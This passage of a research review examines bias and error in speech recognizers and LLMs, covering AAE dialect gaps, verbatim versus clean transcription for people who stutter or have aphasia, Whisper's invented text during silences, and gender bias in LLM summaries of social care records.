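|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Five commercial systems | Interviews | 35% | 19% |
| Scott and colleagues | Four commercial systems, tested in 2022 | Word lists | 20% | 15% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Read sentences | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Whisper-large-v3 | Read sentences | 10.2% | 9.4% |

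These rows don't form a trend, because interviews are much harder to transcribe than read sentences. They do show that the results depend heavily on how one measures a gap. Of the nine recognizers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors on Black speakers, but that was still three times as many as it made on white speakers. Whisper came close to equality partly because it did worse on white speakers, and its remaining gap was too small to be statistically clear. The averages from Scott and colleagues rest on four speakers per group, and IBM's system showed no gap between Black and white speakers. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, warn that inconsistent methods can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend analysing as many speaker and recording variables as the data allow.

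Larger models may not close such gaps on their own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard and minority accents narrowed reliably in only two sets. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations reported by the systems' developers considered accent at all. Metzger and colleagues call this an unofficial language policy, and it resembles the court reporters' certification test. Their recordings did not include AAE, so the comparison is indirect.

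Most of the errors in these studies are probably mishearings rather than silent choices. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, found that two common pronunciations each made recognition slightly worse: dropping the last consonant of a word like "cold", and saying "-in'" for "-ing". Adding a language model to predict likely words from context reduced the number of wrong transcriptions of their target words from 12,734 to 8,283. However, this model had an unusual advantage because its training text included transcripts of the interviews it was tested on.

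A model trained mainly on standard written English might replace dialect with standard wording. Ginjala and colleagues found that recognizers built around an LLM did not have wider racial gaps than older designs. But all the speakers read the same prepared sentences, so the test couldn't show what these recognizers do with a speaker's own grammar.

### A test of what language models write next

Written text provides more direct evidence about grammar. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) audits six open-weight LLMs using 17,479 triplets built from real tweets. Each triplet contains a tweet in AAE, its translation into standard American English, and a translation of that back into AAE. An LLM translated the tweets, and three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of the results. The back-translation helps to separate dialect from meaning, because a translation mistake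 is a less likely explanation if a model treats both AAE versions alike but the standard version differently.

For the continuation test, the researchers cut each tweet in two and compared how probable a model found two possible endings. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", the endings were "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models favoured the standard ending. The score for a tweet with an AAE opening is:

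b = log P(AAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(standard ending | AAE opening)

P is the probability the model gives to an ending after that opening, so a negative score means the model favours switching to standard English. The researchers also made the comparison after standard openings and combined the two results into an overall measure of preference for standard English. This measure was positive for all six models, whichever AAE features the tweets contained. The preference was strongest for features of sentence structure, especially negative concord, in which two or more negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". It was weaker for markers such as habitual "be".

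Spelling could explain some of this preference. Writers spell "Imma" in several ways, which divides its probability among the variants, while "I'm going to" has one accepted spelling. Spelling is unlikely to explain all of it, since negative concord mostly uses ordinary words with standard spellings.

The researchers also asked the models directly which ending fitted better. Four of the six usually picked the standard ending after an AAE opening, DeepSeek-R1 split about evenly, and Gemma 3 picked the AAE ending 63% of the time. These results varied with the set of tweets and where they were cut. Gemma 3 picked the AAE ending only 43% of the time on a separate set of tweets, and Phi-4's rate rose from 40% to 60% when the researchers cut the tweets at their midpoints. They attribute this variation to awkward joins between openings and mismatched endings, and give more weight to the probability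 measure, which changed very little.

The audit measures which continuation a model prefers, and none of the models had to transcribe or summarize. A summarizer works from a source text and an instruction, either of which might keep its output closer to the speaker's grammar. The results make it plausible that an LLM will standardize AAE when it has room to rephrase, such as when it cleans up a rough transcript, but they don't show how often this happens. Researchers could measure this by giving LLMs faithful AAE transcripts to tidy and counting the grammatical features that remain.

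De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, found a similar lean with interview transcripts from CORAAL. With its reasoning mode on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was very good at detecting five features of AAE grammar. But when asked to write the speaker's next turn, it used at least one of those features in 5% of its turns, compared with 14% of the real ones. The models in both studies came out in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

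The audit also tests a remedy called activation steering. An LLM represents text as long lists of numbers in a series of layers. The researchers subtracted the numbers for standard tweets from those for the matching AAE tweets and averaged the result over 7,000 pairs to find a direction from standard English towards AAE. They then shifted the model's numbers slightly in that direction at four layers while it was running, without retraining it. After an AAE opening, the models chose the AAE ending 18 to 24 percentage points more often, but still chose the standard ending between a third and half of the time. Their choices after standard openings changed by no more than three points. Steering also requires someone to decide when a model should favor AAE, and speakers may not all want the same thing.

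### Keeping the dialect or standardizing it

Oral historians have tried both transcribing in dialect and transcribing in standard English. Funderburk (2022) describes this history in the *Oral History Transcription Style Guide* for the Margaret Walker Center, a Black history archive in Mississippi. In a 1930s project that collected Southerners' life stories, the mostly white transcribers wrote in dialect for 85% of Black narrators but only 45% of white ones. The novelist Toni Morrison objected to this kind of spelling because it made Black speech look alien. In the 1970s, partly in reaction to dialect transcription, historians at the University of North Carolina and Columbia University recommended transcribing in standard English, which was meant to protect Black speakers from racist transcripts.

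Speakers may still need that protection, now that software processes transcripts too. The audit's researchers had the models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of tweets received a different label in standard English than in AAE, even after the researchers excluded cases where the two AAE versions received different labels. An LLM that summarizes how a resident or patient felt could make the same mistake. The audit also cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that dialect affected LLMs' judgments of people's employability and criminality, even in models that showed less open racial bias. If an employer ran a faithful transcript of a job interview through such a model, the applicant's grammar could count against her.

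Standardizing can remove facts, but the risk depends on the feature. Standardizing negative concord usually keeps the literal meaning. "I ain't doing no dishes" and "I'm not doing any dishes" make the same claim, although the speaker sounds different. But replacing habitual "be" with "is" changes what the speaker claimed. The models' preference for standard English was strongest for negative concord and weaker for markers like habitual "be". This is somewhat reassuring about factual accuracy, but less so about how speakers come across.

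Standardizing a dialect can harm its speakers even when no facts are lost. Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that consistently failing to recognize a dialect disrespects its speakers, partly because the way people talk belongs to their identity. The point about identity would still apply to a recognizer that recognized the words correctly and then replaced the grammar.

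In its guide, the Margaret Walker Center now takes a middle course. It welcomes a narrator's grammar, sentence structure and word choice as long as the meaning stays clear, but it doesn't respell words to show pronunciation, so "he be" stays and "workin'" becomes "working". This is probably the better default for AAE, because the grammar often carries meaning, while respelling everyday pronunciations mostly invites readers to look down on the speaker. However, it doesn't help speakers whose readers are prejudiced against the grammar itself.

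### What AAE speakers say they want

Most of the research on speakers' preferences concerns chatbots and writing tools, not transcripts. De Timmerman and colleagues summarize two such studies. Basoah and colleagues (2025) found that African American users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognize AAE and when they tried to imitate it. Finch and colleagues (2025) found that AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. The audit also reports that Black users find corrections of their dialect hurtful and that they want to choose when an LLM uses AAE, citing Sandoval and colleagues' *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) for the second point.

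These preferences are compatible because a correction changes words that a person wrote, while an imitation is a machine's own attempt at the dialect, and often a poor one. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, had three LLMs invent interviews with African Americans. One of them, Llama 3, used habitual "be" only 14% as often as real speakers do. The invented life stories often involved absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) found that asking a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping.

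The findings suggest that transcripts should keep the dialect features a speaker used and never add any. Using an LLM to restore AAE to a standardized transcript would be guesswork. But speakers' preferences may vary with the occasion. Heuser and colleagues point out that someone who says "gonna" at a trial or in a formal interview might prefer to see "going to" in print. Researchers could test this by showing AAE speakers two transcripts of their own words and asking which they would want in a court file, a job application or an archive.

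*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou et al., 2025) reviews 44 papers on fairness in speech technology for AAE and similar dialects. Thirty-one came from machine learning and language processing, and only two from linguistics. It finds a serious lack of work on giving communities a say in how developers build and govern these systems.

Where possible, the Margaret Walker Center sends each narrator a draft transcript with a copy of the recording, allows four weeks for corrections, and keeps the corrected draft alongside the final transcript. This works for an archive that interviews willing people one at a time, but someone who calls 911 or is questioned by police on video can't count on seeing a draft.

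## Hesitant speech and the choice between verbatim and clean transcripts

Speakers of every dialect say "um", repeat words and abandon sentences halfway, which linguists call disfluencies. A transcript without them is easier to read, and Heuser and colleagues ranked missing hesitations as less harmful than changed grammar. That ranking fits people who hesitate now and then, but it fits less well for people with aphasia (language loss from brain damage, often a stroke), people who stutter, and communities that use silence to communicate.

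### Who wants hesitations kept

More than one person in a hundred stutters. People who stutter may repeat a sound, stretch it, or block, which means they try to say a word and nothing comes out. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The adults who stutter generally found clean transcripts more useful, because they wanted help with communicating. The pathologists preferred verbatim ones, because they classify disfluencies to assess patients and plan therapy. Clean transcripts also delete the hesitations that clinicians use to diagnose aphasia and follow recovery from it.

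The survey went out through clinicians' networks, and most respondents who stutter called their stutter mild to moderate, so people with severe stutters may feel differently. A person's preferences also vary with the situation. Tang, Li and Wu (2026), in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, showed four people who stutter several transcripts of their own speech. For voice commands, text messages and talking to family, they mostly cared about getting the content across. With people who know little about stuttering, they saw value in a verbatim record. One of them, Tatianna, recalled a job interview in which her stutter was taken for incompetence. She wished an accurate transcript had recorded the stutter, to give her evidence to argue with.

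Some clean transcripts remove self-corrections as well as hesitation. *VAANI* (2026), which describes a collection of speech from across India, gives transcribers the example "I was in my office, no sorry, home" and tells them to keep all of it. A clean version would read "I was home." That is what the speaker meant, and it would suit a colleague reading a text message, but a detective checking an alibi would want to see the correction.

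Both conventions are therefore defensible, and they present the speaker differently. Whether customers are aware of the choice depends on the supplier. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the default output of six commercial services in October 2023 in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*. Most of the services removed fillers, but Amazon's kept both fillers and unfinished words, and Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words. A clinic that switched services could have changed its convention without knowing it. According to McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, many services now let customers choose whether to keep disfluencies, although the options work imperfectly.

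Researchers are not much more open about the choice between verbatim and clean transcripts. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues also reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech. Of the papers mainly about recognizing stuttered speech, about 59% aimed for clean transcripts, mostly without acknowledging the choice. In about 7%, the reviewers couldn't tell which kind the researchers wanted.

### Verbatim transcription also takes judgment

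Even a verbatim transcript depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a hesitation. In the largest public collection of stuttered English, trained annotators who were not clinicians labelled three-second podcast clips by type of disfluency. Their agreement was only 0.25 for blocks and 0.11 for stretched sounds, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Two researchers who stutter later reviewed 2,621 of the clips and changed more than a quarter of the labels, mostly because the annotators had confused ordinary hesitation with stuttering.

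Tang and colleagues worked with people who stutter to write better guidelines. In one recording, a speaker seemed to say "how", then a long "h", then "how" again. Most listeners would write down a repeated word and a stretched sound. Charan, an AI researcher who stutters, heard a block, with the speaker going back to try the word again. He compared a block to repeatedly bumping into a jammed door, and stretching a sound to slowly pushing open a heavy one. Listeners who stutter didn't always agree, though. In another clip, Charan heard a slight block that Wu, who also stutters, couldn't hear even on replaying it.

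These cases raise some doubt about Hammersley's view that there is only one true way to write down the words in a stretch of talk. He may be right about words, but a fragment that someone quickly repeats four or five times isn't quite a word, and two careful listeners can count the repetitions differently.

The guidelines offer a practical way to postpone the choice between verbatim and clean transcripts. Transcribers put the repeated material in brackets, as in "[pr-pr-pr-]prepared", and add a code for the type of stutter. Software can then delete the brackets and their contents to produce a clean transcript, or delete only the symbols to produce a verbatim one. Recovering a verbatim transcript from a clean one requires the recording.

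### Giving a recognizer an instruction

Speech recognizers are rarely trained on transcripts with such careful notation. When Wagner and colleagues trained Whisper on a mix of verbatim and clean transcripts, it kept some hesitations and dropped others. This happened because the transcripts included "um" in some examples and omitted it in others. Those examples push the network in opposite directions, and nothing in the input indicates which convention applies.

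The uncertainty also shows up when a trained model transcribes speech. Wagner and colleagues had Whisper produce ten candidate transcripts of the same audio. The two most different candidates typically differed by about 15% of their characters on meeting speech with disfluencies, but barely differed on audiobook readings.

The remedy is a set of mode tags, special markers that stand at the start of the model's text and specify verbatim or clean output. Training with them goes as follows:

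1. Every recording gets two transcripts, one verbatim and one clean.
2. For each training example, the software picks one of the two modes at random and puts the matching tags in front.
3. It then trains the network to produce the transcript for that mode.

The audio is the same in both modes, so only the tag indicates whether the target transcript includes "um". The network learns to make its output depend on the tag, and the user can then get a verbatim or clean transcript by choosing the matching tag.

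Whisper needed little training to mark disfluencies. In one test, the researchers froze the whole network and trained only the numbers that represent 27 new markers. The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the real disfluencies and marks few false ones, rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German, although all the verbatim training examples were in English. When they also trained the part of the network that writes text, the scores reached 91% and 94%. A comparison model without tags reached only 60% in German. Tags also improved clean transcripts in English, where the error rate against clean references was 9.4% with tags and 18.8% without.

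The German test used 202 recordings with planned hesitations, which are probably much easier to transcribe than the speech of someone struggling to find a word after a stroke. The researchers made the clean training transcripts by having GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM, remove fillers from the verbatim ones and reduce repetitions and false starts to the corrected wording. The clean mode therefore follows an LLM's standard for clean speech, including which self-corrections to drop.

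Keeping hesitations in training transcripts may even help a recognizer with the other words. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems*, trained Whisper on recordings of people learning English. The word error rate was 5.5% when the training transcripts included realistic "um" and "uh", and 6.2% when hesitations were removed. The scoring ignored fillers in both cases, so the improvement came from ordinary words. Marking every hesitation with a vague symbol gave an error rate of 7.2%, which was worse than leaving hesitations out.

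### When the error rate measures style

Wagner and colleagues used two standard test sets to estimate how much of a recognizer's WER comes from following a different convention from the reference. They defined content loss as the share of words in the clean reference that are missing from the recognizer's output, and treated the rest of the WER as a difference of style:

style mismatch = WER − content loss

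On AMI, a collection of recorded meetings, about 60% of Whisper's WER was style mismatch by this measure. On TED-LIUM, a collection of talks, Whisper's WER was 5.7% or 7.3% depending on which reference transcript the researchers used, but its content loss was 3.8% with both.

The subtraction probably overstates the role of style, because it counts every added word as a style difference. Suppose the reference is "I took the pills" and the recognizer writes "I never took the pills." No reference word is missing, so the content loss is zero, and the formula attributes the entire 25% WER to style. The 60% is better read as an upper estimate, though even half of that would be a lot for a score that developers use to compare products.

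Scoring speech recognizers against reference transcripts in several styles gives a fuller picture of their performance. McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024) proposed this for speech recognition in general in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 recognizers on 3,430 samples of stuttered speech against both verbatim and clean references, and the top model depended on the reference style. NVIDIA's Canary came first against the clean references, with a WER of 13.9%. Another NVIDIA model came first against the verbatim references, with 17.2%, but only fifth against the clean ones, with 27.4%.

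Canary, like Whisper, produces each piece of text partly from the text before it, so it tends to continue with something fluent. The model that scored best on the verbatim references relies almost entirely on the sound at each moment, so it is more likely to write down a broken syllable. Design isn't the only factor, since Canary still came second on them.

A preference for fluent text can also hide mistakes. One speaker said "you're you're you're a bully", and Canary transcribed it as "you're bullied", which turns an accusation into something close to sympathy. Another speaker stuttered on "bureaucratic" in the phrase "bureaucratic stuff", which became "your bureaucratic self". Both are errors under any transcription convention, but they look like clean transcription, so a reader would have little reason to check them.

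### Text invented during pauses

Some recognizers have also written sentences where nobody was speaking. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke (2025) summarizes her study with four colleagues of Whisper as it was in 2023. They used 13,140 samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with aphasia and a control group without it. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented text, and the researchers judged nearly 40% of the inventions harmful. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. In another transcript, it added thanks for watching to the end of a retelling of Cinderella. Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia and in recordings that contained proportionally less speech. The researchers found nothing similar in five competing services.

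Whisper relies partly on the words it has already produced, so some continuations remain more probable than others even when the audio contains no speech. Sign-offs like "thanks for watching" probably come from online video.

Whisper large-v3, the version that researchers now usually test, still has the problem. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) reports that the model wrote text for 61.9% of silent clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a rate of 40.3% for various sounds without speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), the rate ranged from 63% to 95% depending on the collection of noises. These percentages aren't comparable with the 1% from AphasiaBank, because the AphasiaBank samples contained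 speech. They show that the fault persists, but not how often it now affects a patient who pauses mid-sentence.

Filters that detect silence help, but only where the software around the model includes them. Retraining can address the cause, usually by adding silent clips with empty transcripts to the training data. Used alone, this method has a serious side effect. The version that produced text for the fewest silent clips, only 16.7%, also deleted 58% of repeated speech. Repetition is one of the main forms of stuttering, so a fix meant to protect people who pause could delete words spoken by people who stutter.

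*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* addresses this by using a synthetic voice to record 40,891 phrases, in 100 languages, that Whisper tends to invent. Training on these recordings alongside the silent ones teaches the model to write "thanks for watching" only when somebody says it. The share of silent clips for which the model wrote text fell to 2.4%, and it also recovered more of the phrases that people had spoken. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without voices, down from 99.9%.

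The fault may outlast Whisper, because developers have used its transcripts to train other recognizers. Canary-1B-v2, which scored best against clean references in the stuttering test, was trained partly on a data set built with Whisper transcripts.

A sentence the system invents is an error, but the developer has to choose how strongly to suppress text during silence. Stronger suppression removes more invented sentences but also loses more real ones, and the user of the transcript never learns what balance the developer chose.

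### Three transcripts of aphasic speech

In May 2026, *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, by Choi, Teleki and colleagues, measured how much the choice of reference transcript changes a speech recognizer's score for people with aphasia, which made the dispute over conventions a dispute about justice. The study used about nine hours of AphasiaBank recordings from 59 speakers: 29 controls; 18 people with fluent aphasia, in which speech flows but the words are often wrong; and 12 with non-fluent aphasia, in which speech comes slowly and in short pieces.

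Transcribers at Rev typed each recording under three conventions. The verbatim version kept everything. The clean version removed disfluencies and normalized grammar, so it also involved a choice about dialect. For the legal version, transcribers kept hedges such as "I think", which can matter as evidence, but could tidy a false start inside a word. The researchers scored seven recognizer configurations, five of them from Rev. The other two were Whisper large-v3 and CrisperWhisper, an adaptation of Whisper for keeping disfluencies.

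The table gives the WER of one of them, version 2 of Rev's recognizer in verbatim mode. Within each row, the output is the same and only the reference transcript changes.

| Speakers | Verbatim reference | Legal reference | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 9.81% | 10.46% | 17.38% |
| Controls | 4.03% | 5.71% | 8.76% |
| Fluent aphasia | 14.95% | 13.92% | 26.06% |
| Non-fluent aphasia | 17.53% | 19.60% | 30.44% |
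| Gap between non-fluent and control | 13.50 points | 13.89 points | 21.68 points |

Most of the rise in errors under the clean reference comes from insertions, such as an "um" that the recognizer correctly transcribed. Speakers with aphasia produce more disfluencies, so they have more of these errors counted against them, and the gap between them and other speakers widens by 60% even though the recognizer's output is the same.

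When the same recognizer ran in clean mode, the gap was larger against the verbatim reference (19.84 points) than against the clean one (10.72 points). An auditor who used only verbatim references would conclude that verbatim mode was fairer to people with non-fluent aphasia, while one who used only clean references would conclude that clean mode was.

CrisperWhisper's results show why a product's description should not be taken on trust. It is described as a verbatim transcription model, but its word error rate against the verbatim reference was 29.67%, compared with 23.85% for ordinary Whisper, and it did best against the legal reference. A model can learn to keep hesitations and still struggle with aphasic speech, so good results on planned hesitations, like those in the mode-tag experiments, need to be checked on speech from real patients.

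Rev's recognizers had an advantage because Rev's own transcribers wrote the references, following Rev's guidelines. The first author also did part of the work as an intern there. These ties to Rev make the comparison with Whisper unreliable, but they don't affect comparisons of one output against three references. The non-fluent group had only 12 speakers, so a few unusual people could change the results, and the researchers call for statistical checks that they didn't run.

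### Epistemic Injustice Distance

Choi and colleagues argue that enforcing a single convention wrongs these speakers. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which is harm done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form, testimonial injustice, occurs when prejudice makes listeners believe someone less than they should. Another, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people lack concepts for their own experience because others shaped the shared concepts without them. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no common name for what was happening to them.

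Aphasic speech differs from that example, since the concepts exist. Clinicians have long had conventions that treat hesitation as meaningful. The complaint is that the people who score recognizers don't use them. To put a number on the cost, Choi and colleagues define the Epistemic Injustice Distance (EID) of a group of speakers:

EID = average over the group's recordings of (WER under the enforced convention − lowest WER under any legitimate convention)

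They treat clean transcripts as the enforced convention, because the best-known test sets use them. For the recognizer in the table, the lowest score for both controls and non-fluent speakers comes from the verbatim reference:

- Controls: 8.76 − 4.03 = 4.73 points
- Non-fluent aphasia: 30.44 − 17.53 = 12.91 points

Choi and colleagues interpret the 8.18-point difference as an extra burden that the choice of transcription convention places on people with non-fluent aphasia.

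The arithmetic is sound, but calling the result an injustice requires further steps. A low score in a laboratory doesn't make anyone disbelieve a patient. The harm would come later, if developers tuned their products to a clean reference and the products then deleted things the patient needed on record. This is plausible, given how much weight developers put on WER, but the experiment demonstrates only the low score. The argument also assumes that clean transcripts serve these speakers poorly, but many people who stutter prefer them. Mei and colleagues, who surveyed seven people with aphasia, themselves give removing stutters as an example of a preference that an audit should respect.

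EID can be zero for every group even when error rates differ widely between them. This happens with version 3 of Rev's recognizer in clean mode, because the clean reference is both the enforced one and the one it does best on. Its WER was 21.61% for non-fluent speakers with aphasia, nearly three times the 7.77% for controls. In their appendix, Choi and colleagues write that in such cases "all groups are equally well-served by the matching convention", but these figures contradict that.

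Elsewhere they explain more carefully that EID separates the effect of the convention from ordinary recognition errors. They add that even a blank transcript would score zero, because every convention would count every word as missing. This is a fair defence of EID as a narrow measure, but it also means that a developer could bring EID to zero by deleting every hesitation, which is the behaviour that prompted the complaint.

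The worked figures also don't match the formula. The formula uses the most favourable convention for each recording, while the worked figures appear to average each group's scores under each convention and then use the lowest average. Suppose a group has two recordings, and the recognizer scores 20% on both against the clean reference, but 10% on one and 30% on the other against the verbatim reference. Both conventions average 20%, so the worked method gives an EID of zero. The formula uses the lowest score for each recording, 10% and 20%, and gives (10 + 0) / 2, or 5 points.

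The average of the lowest scores cannot be higher than the lowest average, so with the same averaging throughout, the published EIDs may be too small but not too large. Those reported as zero for Rev's clean mode might be above zero. The 8.18-point difference could grow or shrink, depending on scores for individual recordings, which the paper doesn't list.

### Reporting a range

The paper's practical proposal, WER-Range, holds up better than EID. Developers would report the lowest and highest WER across the legitimate conventions instead of one number. For Rev's version 2 in verbatim mode, the range is 9.81% to 17.38% overall, 4.03% to 8.76% for controls, and 17.53% to 30.44% for people with non-fluent aphasia. The two groups' ranges don't overlap, so the recognizer did worse on the non-fluent group whichever convention one prefers. WER-Range also shows a gap in the clean mode, despite its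 EID of zero, with ranges of 7.77% to 11.75% for controls and 21.61% to 35.35% for the non-fluent group.

CrisperWhisper had the narrowest range of the seven but also the most errors, so a narrow range is not a sign of quality. If a range has no labels, a hospital also has to guess which end applies to its own records. A buyer needs the fuller version that Choi and colleagues offer, which lists each score with its convention.

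Transcribing every test recording three times costs money, though developers can reuse the transcripts for years. Choi and colleagues suggest starting with 10% to 20% of a test set and continuing only if the scores diverge. Their cheapest suggestion, which requires no new transcripts, is to label the score with the transcript style, so a developer who now reports "WER 15%" would write "WER 15% (non-verbatim)".

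### Who decides which conventions count

Both EID and WER-Range depend on a list of legitimate conventions. Adding a convention can lower the best score but never raise it, so as the list grows, EID never falls and WER-Range never narrows. Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of control over how unfair a recognizer looks.

Choi and colleagues require a convention to appear in professional guidelines, annotation manuals or similar standards, to serve an identifiable purpose, and not to have been designed to make a particular system look good or bad. Court reporting rules and clinicians' codes for aphasia easily meet these conditions. Requiring professional recognition favours groups that already have professions supporting them, and Choi and colleagues admit that the recognized conventions for marginalized speech often come from researchers who study a community rather than from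 its members. The stuttering guidelines from Tang and colleagues are a promising exception, because people who stutter helped to write them and four of the speakers checked how the guidelines worked on their own speech.

Speakers need a say in which convention applies to a particular record. A patient might want a clean transcript for an email to her employer and a verbatim one for her therapist. Storing a verbatim transcript and displaying a clean one would serve both purposes, and would be a sensible default for clinics and courts, where details may matter later. However, the stored version could reach an employer or insurer who mistakes hesitation for incompetence. If transcripts were labeled, readers would know which version they have, but they still wouldn't know whether the speaker agreed to it.

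A longer list of conventions wouldn't be enough to capture silence, because software and annotators can miss it. Adedotun, a medical student who reviewed his own recordings for Tang and colleagues, wanted a label for silence because during a block he may be trying to speak without making a sound. Speech software tends to ignore silence or treat it as the end of a turn. People in Toyin and Apampa's survey complained that voice assistants stopped listening during blocks. Mei and colleagues had to change a setting in Microsoft's service because the default model stopped transcribing during long pauses. Annotators can also miss silent blocks, because automatic timestamps tend to mark only the stretches with words.

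WER doesn't measure any of this, because it counts only words. A transcript that notes a ten-second silence and one that omits it get the same score as long as their words match.

The loss may be even greater in Wadeye, in Australia's Northern Territory. Rodriguez Louro writes that a sustained silence there is part of what a speaker is communicating. Transcription systems from elsewhere usually replace it with a hesitation mark or an ellipsis, or cut it. She advises transcribers to state their conventions and acknowledge what their system can't represent. Writing "(12 seconds)" would record the silence, but a magistrate who didn't know the custom could still read it as reluctance to answer.

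## AI summaries of social care and medical records

Few doctors or social workers have time to read full transcripts, so they work from short notes. Someone who has never met a patient may decide on her care after reading one. Software now drafts many of these notes. Some tools condense case notes that people have already written. Others, called AI scribes, record a conversation, convert it to text with a speech recognizer, and use an LLM to turn the text into a note. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

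An LLM learns what to treat as important from text that people wrote, and people often write about men and women differently. If what it treats as important depends on gender, a woman and a man with the same needs could end up with different records.

### The same care record with the gender changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on real records from a London local authority. Social workers there had written "pen portraits", short descriptions of how an older person was managing, between 2010 and 2020. Rickman ran a counterfactual swap on them, which means changing one attribute of the input, here gender, and comparing the outputs. The procedure had four steps:

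1. Llama 3, an LLM from Meta, copied out each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected.
2. Llama 3 then rewrote the clean copy with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Jones is an older lady" became "Mr Jones is an older gentleman".
3. Software compared the two versions and discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, ignoring words like "man" and "woman".
4. Four models summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. The other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

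This left 617 portraits, 361 of them originally about women. The experiment produced 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6), or 14,808 pairs.

The test relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person if each possible output is just as probable when only the person's gender changes:

P(summary s | record about a woman) = P(summary s | same record about a man), for every s

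Rickman compared sentiment, themes and individual words across thousands of summaries, because a single pair of summaries can't show whether gender affected the wording. The models generate text partly at random, so two summaries of one text will differ even if gender plays no part.

Rickman measured sentiment with two programs that score how positive a sentence sounds. Rickman dropped a third program because it scored the male and female versions of the original portraits differently, before any model had summarized them. Scores from the remaining two were only weakly correlated (0.09), but both programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women. A more positive summary isn't necessarily better for the women, because a sentence about a fracture is likely to score as negative, and leaving it out can make the summary more positive.

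Rickman measured themes by counting words from lists covering health, appearance and subjective judgments such as "rude". Each pair of descriptions used these words equally often for both genders, so any gender difference in the summaries that is too large to be chance must come from the summarizer.

| Words counted in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
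| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 4.7% more physical health words and 8.1% more mental health words for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. The older models showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma. BART, for instance, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men.

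Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. It used "despite" more often for women, usually in sentences about how well they coped. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For a woman with the same record, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

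A single pair like this could differ by chance, so the totals are better evidence. Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 invented case notes.

Some of the gap may come from a difference in wording unrelated to health. Gemma often opened women's summaries by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but opened men's by describing the man. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in summaries for women and 2,726 times in those for men. When a summary has a length limit, this opening leaves less room for diagnoses.

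Gemma seems to have omitted women's conditions rather than invented conditions for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that wasn't in the portrait. But the search covered only diagnoses, so it couldn't detect an unsupported claim that someone was independent.

Many of the differences between Gemma's summaries for men and women fit the definition of a silent choice. It called one man "a disabled individual" and the woman with the same record "a wheelchair user". A social worker could defend either phrase, and some would prefer "a wheelchair user", but choosing between them by gender is hard to defend.

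### From wording to care

Care managers use records to decide how quickly to act and how much help to offer. Rickman argues that a manager who reads about a man's "complex medical history" will probably think he needs more help than a woman whose summary mentions that she lives in a town house, even if their needs are the same. He may then get help sooner. An in-person visit should correct some of this impression, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a full correction.

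The argument is plausible, but no care managers read the summaries in the experiment. Researchers could test the effect on care decisions by giving each manager one summary from a pair and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

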